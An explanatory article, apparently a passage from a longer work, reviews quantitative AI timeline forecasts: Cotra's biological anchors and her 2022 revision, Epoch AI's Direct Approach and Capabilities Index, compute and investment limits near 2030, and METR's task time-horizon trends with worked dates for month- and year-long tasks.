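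The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They multiply three quantities:

Training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The first quantity comes from the brain's processing power. The number of examples depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has, and Cotra estimated it from experiments with existing models. The second quantity, the *effective horizon length*, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback immediately, whereas a business strategy might take months to show results. Making the horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times more computation. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in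 the report.

The second step is to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. Cotra made three assumptions:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

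OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 10¹¹ times as many. In a simplified calculation, multiplying the three growth rates gives an increase of about 2.5-fold a year, so training would reach that amount in 28 years, around 2048. Cotra's full calculation covers all the anchors, the price and efficiency limits, and a faster rise in spending before 2025. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

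Cotra warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra also expected the method to overstate the chance of AI arriving very soon, because it ignores obstacles such as regulation. It would probably understate the chance later in the century, when researchers might have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

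### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that Cotra now thought automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, because the automated researchers could then develop AI to automate other fields. She had previously assumed that AI would have to automate science in general. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the work ten times faster would reduce that to one year. Automating one field should also require a smaller model than automating all of them.

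This made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and thought that training this ability would require long examples that take a lot of computation. A model that only speeds up AI research might not need this ability. Software provides plenty of training data and quick feedback, so a coding model could learn inefficiently and still be useful. Cotra therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough.

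Some inputs also changed. Cotra's figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low, partly because it used an ordinary rental price and large companies pay less. Profitable AI products would probably attract more investment, and AI might begin to help with research, so spending and algorithmic progress could both outpace a fixed trend. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

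Cotra was unsure how far to trust the new numbers. A large revision can make the earlier forecast look foolish, which gives forecasters a reason to change their minds too slowly. But most of Cotra's social circle already believed in short timelines, which could encourage changing too quickly. None of the revisions directly corrected the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, although a reader asked about it at the time.

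### A comparison of models, and the Direct Approach

By late 2022 there were enough quantitative models for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, to compare them in a literature review. *Inside-view* models, such as Cotra's, estimate the inputs AGI needs and how fast they are growing. *Outside-view* models, such as Davidson's, rely on broad historical patterns. Another outside-view model is based on how often the world economy has switched to a much faster mode of growth.

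The inside-view models gave much earlier dates than the outside-view models. Cotra's median was 2052, while Davidson's method and the other outside-view models did not reach a 50% probability this century. Epoch AI's staff weighted the models by how much they trusted them, giving half the weight to Cotra's and 28% to Davidson's. The weighted average did not reach 50% until 2089.

Forecasts by individuals and groups using their own judgment had a combined median of 2045. Epoch AI thought most of these forecasters were reasoning from recent AI progress rather than historical base rates. The forecasting group Samotsvety, for example, moved its dates earlier largely because it relied less on outside-view models. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates depended heavily on the weights and the averaging method, and the 44-year gap between 2045 and 2089 supports this.

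In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a model that estimates the compute requirement without a comparison to biology. It begins with a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how a language model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so the errors can't fall below some minimum above zero. The closer they get to that minimum, the harder it becomes to tell the model's text from a person's.

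Suppose an ideal judge reads a text, and each word provides, on average, an amount of evidence e that a machine wrote it. The judge needs about 4.6/e words to reach odds of 100 to 1, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. That is 460 words if e is 0.01, and 4,600 if training reduces e to 0.001. A forecaster chooses a length at which passing for human would show real ability, such as the length of a scientific paper, and uses the scaling law to find the compute required. The forecaster also has to adjust for human judges being less perceptive than an ideal one.

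The Direct Approach's estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because an AI could do a scientist's job without being able to imitate one. However, the estimate assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the training runs used to fit it. Training has also changed since 2023, and much recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The scaling law covers only next-word prediction, so the Direct Approach may overstate how much training compute AGI needs.

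### Whether the anchors constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that Cotra's whole method was unsound. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), describes two parts to the objection. The first is that the anchors are not trustworthy. A brain and a computer program can reach the same result in very different ways, so the number of operations one uses is a poor guide to how many the other needs.

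The second part of Yudkowsky's argument was that AI would advance through new ideas that would make estimates based on the methods of 2020 irrelevant. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, and a steady trend in the efficiency of existing machines would not have predicted that. This was also a reason to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones.

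The spread of the anchors supports the first part. Epoch AI's literature review gives their range as 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra used her judgment, not experimental results, to weight each part of that range, so the median also depended partly on it.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the report useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he argued that engineers should need no more computation than evolution used to produce human intelligence, because evolution worked by blind trial and error and engineers can search more cleverly. If that amount, or something well below it, becomes affordable this century, AGI is a serious possibility in that time even if nobody knows the exact requirement.

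This reply works for the evolution anchor but less well for the neural network anchors, which carried 65% of the weight. Evolution and a human childhood can produce general intelligence, but it does not follow that a brain-sized network trained with the methods of 2020 would become generally intelligent.

Alexander offers a different defense, arguing that the choice of anchor matters less than it seems. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and a calculation that uses only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. With fast exponential growth, even a large error in the requirement shifts the date by only a few years. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in the simplified calculation above, a requirement 100 times too high delays the forecast date by five years, and at 10-fold growth by two.

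Alexander also finds that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened by early 2026. AI had improved mostly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The largest surprise was the arrival in 2024 of models that compute for longer before answering, but Alexander considers this change too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but progress with existing methods moved the expected date earlier before anything replaced them.

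### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close to what happened, but Cotra seriously underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Alexander, using Epoch AI's data, puts the actual rate at about 200%, or a tripling every year. Cotra also didn't account for training runs getting longer. Both errors made the forecast too late.

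Cotra had identified the weak point in 2020, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then assumed a slower rate for general intelligence, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more of the easy improvements remain. The original rate was therefore too low for advanced AI, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further.

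Alexander's figures for compute and algorithms combine to about 10.7-fold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold under Cotra's assumptions. In the simplified calculation, the faster rate closes the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor in less than 11 years instead of 28, which moves the date from about 2048 to about 2031.

Other forecasters did no better than Cotra at predicting the inputs to her model. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' figures gave only a 35% chance of affording enough compute by 2070, whereas Cotra's own figures gave about 46% by 2050. Some of the tournament's forecasts for 2024 were already wrong by 2023, even though the forecasters had two more years of data than Cotra.

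Some critics did identify the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's complexity hid its dependence on one or two poorly supported numbers, such as its estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed, and criticized the model for using single values for uncertain inputs, which made the range of dates too narrow. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

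The retrospectives provide much less evidence about whether the anchors were right, because nobody will know how much compute AGI requires until somebody builds it. Crox's work shows how much still depends on that number. Crox updated Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI that helps with research and predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Correcting the model's estimates of growth in compute and algorithms moved the date to late 2034.

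Crox then also lowered the compute needed for full automation, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², based on an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030. Roughly half of the ten-year shift comes from the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admits is "hard to ground empirically", though Alexander cites the 2030 date as though the growth figures alone produced it.

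## Extrapolating compute and benchmark scores

Crox's 2030 date depends on a guess about how much computation full automation needs. Forecasters can put off that guess by extrapolating measured trends in the resources that go into the leading AI models and in those models' benchmark scores. More training compute and better algorithms both increase a model's *effective compute*, and models with more effective compute score higher. If these inputs keep growing at their recent rates, scores should keep rising.

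### From compute to scores

The scaling law behind the Direct Approach predicts a model's errors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use one that links compute to benchmark performance instead:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability score, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how strongly the score responds to compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the members of a family share a training recipe.

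The average k was 0.168. Because the score rises with the logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, about 0.39 (0.168 × 2.3). OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so that amount equals a little over a third of the gap between them.

Better algorithms and data raise b. An increase of Δb has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k), and a model's effective compute is its actual training compute times that factor. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute each year.

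The formula predicts roughly how a bigger model built with the same recipe will score. It doesn't predict which jobs the model could do, when a company will train it, or what score would amount to AGI. The value of k is also uncertain. It was 0.12 in one family and 0.20 in another, and the resulting estimates of algorithmic progress range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

Turning the formula into a forecast requires knowing how fast its inputs are growing. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), except the software figure, which is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

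| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms and data | 10-fold (80% interval: 2-fold to 50-fold) |

The first three figures are consistent, since 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute. The software figure is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about threefold a year, based on what it costs to run models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's guess is higher partly because it tries to include reinforcement learning, which the published estimates mostly miss. Taken at face value, Epoch AI's numbers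 imply that effective compute grows 50-fold a year, but the interval allows anything from 10-fold to 250-fold.

This uncertainty barely affects a simple extrapolation of scores, which researchers measure directly, but it matters a great deal when forecasting what would happen if compute grew more slowly. With Ho and colleagues' central figures, a fivefold annual rise in compute adds about 0.27 to the score each year and better software adds about 0.30, which together roughly match the observed rise of 0.55. By these estimates, progress would continue at about half its present speed even if training compute stayed flat.

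But software progress may itself depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At the scale of 2023's largest models, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Software progress may therefore come largely from two old inventions that improve efficiency more as training runs grow. If so, slower compute growth would slow software progress too.

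The experiments behind this result used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusion depends on extending their trends to 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI also attributes much of software progress to better training data, such as text that other models generate for training. It notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger training runs do.

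### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the leading models approach full marks. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines 41 of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The formula describes an S-shaped logistic curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

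To see how this puts two benchmarks on one scale, suppose that both have a slope of 0.1 and that the older one has a difficulty of 120. Model A has been tested on both, but Model B only on the new one.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | not taken | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. Model A scored 73% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, at 130. It scored 12% on the new benchmark, which puts its capability 20 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 150. Model B scored 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability is also 150. The formula predicts that Model B would score 95% on the old benchmark, which it never took.

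The real calculation has to find the slopes as well as the capabilities and difficulties, so it needs far more scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The logistic curve also shows why small gains on a hard benchmark can matter. With a slope of 0.1, moving from 2% to 4% takes 7.1 points of capability, nearly as much as the 8.1 needed to move from 10% to 20%, because both steps roughly double the odds of a correct answer. Moving from 45% to 55% takes only 4 points. However, on a test of 100 questions, the step from 2% to 4% is just two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

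Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line over time. Their method does not assume this trend, because it uses no information about dates or compute. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the leader would reach about 194 in September 2028. Nobody knows whether AGI corresponds to a score of 180, 200 or 300, so the extrapolation does not give a date for AGI.

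### Whether progress has sped up

A straight-line forecast also goes wrong if the slope changes, and it seems to have changed in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that two straight lines fit the data best when they split at April 2024, with capability growing 1.95 times as fast afterwards. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later applied a stricter test to four measures: the ECI, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A curve that fits past data only because it is flexible tends to do badly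 on such a test.

Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines fit the scores best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Scores jumped immediately when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the ECI, their line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

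WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields quickly, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. AGI has to cover that work too, so a forecaster who applies the faster slope to all office work is assuming, without evidence from this test, that progress there has also sped up.

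The test also doesn't show whether the acceleration is over, because several curves that keep getting steeper fitted almost as well as the two straight lines. These fits are similar over the past few years but diverge widely by 2030.

The evidence for a second acceleration in 2026 is mixed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's index, but a reader pointed out that these were converted from Anthropic's own figures. Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. According to the website Globaia, METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025.

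### Whether the scale has equal steps

All these comparisons assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear in its FAQ, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Benchmark results alone can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the curve used to convert scores into capability. A different S-shaped curve could fit about as well and space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, any part of the capability scale could be stretched or squeezed and still match the data, as long as the models stayed in the same order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation, since its values of 9 for corundum and 10 for diamond are only ranks.

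Words like "exponential" and "accelerating" have no fixed meaning when they describe AI capability, because there is no single correct scale for measuring it. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks that AI could complete. The same progress is therefore a straight line on a chart of ECI scores and an exponential curve on a chart of task length.

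The acceleration of 2024 could be partly an artifact. Around that time, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. Adding these benchmarks to the index tilts it toward those skills, so steady improvement could look like an acceleration. The newer tests also tend to separate models more sharply, whereas WeirdML, the one measure without a break, has a shallow slope. If the other three measures share this bias, their agreement is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems.

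A forecast can be useful even if each point on the ECI does not represent the same amount of intelligence. Suppose a forecaster expects the leading model to pass a score of 200 in 2029. Stretching the scale would change both the threshold's value and the shape of the trend, but the trend would still cross the threshold in 2029. The forecaster does need a scale on which the trend has been regular enough to predict new results, which is what Epoch AI's test checks. A straight line on the ECI is useful because it has predicted later scores.

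Forecasters can also use quantities that have natural units. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. That decline can meaningfully be called exponential because a dollar is the same unit at every level of capability. The same reasoning applies to the number of operations needed to reach a fixed score.

This reply rescues the extrapolation of scores, but not the claim that AI in general is getting better at an accelerating rate.

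### Limits around 2030

Forecasters may be able to estimate when AGI is most likely to arrive without knowing what benchmark score it requires. Benjamin Todd made this argument in 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, and updated it in October 2026. Each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute and research effort. Companies can't keep doing this at the present rate much beyond 2030, because they will run short of chips, electricity, money or researchers. AI is therefore passing through possible thresholds for AGI unusually fast now, but will slow down later.

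This illustration assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 5% chance of producing AGI. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, which would make the chance 5.4% a year. If growth fell to twofold a year, the chance would drop to 1.5%. But progress might not slow if AI becomes good enough to do the research, or to earn enough to pay for its own expansion, before growth hits its limits.

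The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that these chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so AI's share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. World chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year. A tenfold increase would take about five years, compared with about two years if computing power tripled annually.

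Training compute has grown fivefold a year while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold, and companies can't sustain that difference indefinitely. Part of the difference came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the leading companies should reach that length around 2027.

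The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's. This supports the claim of a slowdown, though it could come several years before or after 2030.

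The largest cloud companies will invest about $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to projections in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Once the leading companies' share stops rising, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

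Revenue might make that possible. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year, and guesses that AI close to AGI would bring in around $10 trillion a year. A hundredfold increase would take 2.7 years at the growth rate of the first nine months of 2026 (5.5-fold a year) and 4.2 years at threefold. But the rate is volatile, and earlier in 2026 Todd had calculated it at eightfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows no slowdown in spending as of November 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

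Electricity supply seems more likely to delay the expansion of AI computing than to limit its eventual size. At recent sales levels, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%, which would require a great many new power plants. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, and Epoch AI finds that they can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years.

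**Data.** Reinforcement learning has eased a shortage of text that once seemed likely to stop progress before 2030, because developers can train the next model on correct solutions found by the current one. 80,000 Hours expects this to take more time and compute in fields such as business strategy than in mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning already accounts for most training compute, so the compute used for it can now grow only as fast as the total.

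The evidence for slower growth in compute is fairly strong, but Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029. Its reasons are that even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and that researchers would keep improving models with the compute they had.

80,000 Hours gives about a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and says each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points. If the first period ends with 2029, the chance is about 15% a year until then. If such AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the estimates still imply an even chance that it arrives over the following six years, or about 11% a year. The annual chance therefore falls by only about a quarter when the limits start to take effect.

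## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given success rate. It is easier to picture than a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't show which jobs a model could take over. If the horizon keeps doubling at a regular pace, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach a month or a year.

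### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip that makes a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

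METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt all but the shortest tasks. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they earn bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

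The model then attempts every task several times as an agent (eight times in the 2025 study, six now), and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

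Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its β was about 1. With those values, the curve predicts a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An AI with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

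### How the trend changed

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. Among models released in 2024, the doubling time was about three months, but there were too few of them to support a forecast. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for that year was around 135 days. This was faster than the long-run trend, but there had been none of the very large jumps that some people had thought possible.

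METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this speed-up came from changing the measurement, since the old tasks gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

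Models soon became too good for the new tasks as well. METR can't tell where a model's success rate drops below half unless the tasks include some that the model usually fails. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

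Even so, this was far ahead of the old trend. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the best horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and that at the 2019–2025 growth rate it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview had achieved most of that increase by March.

METR published its next update on November 20, 2026, with a second suite of tasks (TH2), some of them much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months across the TH1.1 and TH2 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

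### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also includes tasks where a program can't check the quality of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose such tasks because automating AI research would require similar judgment. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before that model's release in September.

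Models have nevertheless improved at designing tests. METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But an AI can apparently reach that bar without producing anything METR would want to use.

Forecasters cannot calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades a year apart, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have years of data to extrapolate from for work that a program can check, but almost none for work that needs judgment.

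### Working out the dates

The time until the horizon reaches a target length is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target ÷ present horizon). A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours. Reaching a month takes 3.4 doublings, or about 12 months at the recent rate and 24 months at the old one. The table's starting point is March 2026.

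| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach the work-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Both columns give earlier dates. GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's index in September 2026, fits the faster column better.

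Uncertainty about the starting point has a modest effect. At the fast rate, AI would reach a horizon of one work month after 15 months if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, and after 6 months if it was 55 hours.

**Higher reliability.** Few companies would give an AI a month-long project if it had an even chance of failing. The 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between a fifth and a sixth for GPT-5. If the ratio for Mythos Preview was a fifth, its 80% horizon was a little over three hours. The 80% horizon would then reach a work month around December 2027 at the fast rate or July 2029 at the slow one.

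On the same assumption, AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability before the end of 2026 at either rate. In spring 2026, LEAP's median forecast for this was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Those dates look too late unless the trend slowed right after the panelists gave their forecasts, or the ratio was much lower than a fifth.

An 80% success rate is still low for a lot of work. With a β of 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon, which adds about two years to each date at the fast rate. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend.

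**Faster than exponential.** All these dates assume that the doubling time stays fixed. In a *superexponential* trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon reaches a work month after 11 months instead of 12, and a work year after 19 instead of 25. After 36 months it has passed every length, because 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36. The type of trend therefore barely affects forecasts for month-long tasks, but it can shift forecasts for much longer tasks by years.

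An AI would have an infinite horizon if it succeeded at least half the time on tasks of any length. Something like this is plausible because an AI has to learn to plan and recover from mistakes to go from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, whereas somebody who can run a one-year project probably already has the skills to run a two-year one.

The data so far do not settle whether the horizons are growing exponentially or faster. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has fallen since then, but a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would also explain that. November's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is, if anything, longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, although the tasks were different.

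In a 2025 forum thread, *tdko's Shortform*, one reader took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted a horizon of four hours by the end of that year. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was around three hours in March 2026, the curve was off by months rather than years.

### Which length would count as AGI

Nobody has shown that an AI with a one-year time horizon would be AGI, or that one with a one-month horizon would not be. The AI Futures Project uses a time horizon to forecast when its Automated Coder will arrive, and has to choose the required length by judgment.

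As with the biological anchors, a wrong guess about the threshold changes the date little because growth is fast. At the recent rate, a threshold ten times longer adds only 12 months. The bigger difficulty is that the horizons are measured on software tasks, while AGI has to cover nearly all cognitive work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than the one for software and grows equally fast, it will reach any given length two years later at the recent rate and almost four years later at the slower one. If it grows more slowly than the software horizon, the software trend can't be used to predict when it will reach that length.

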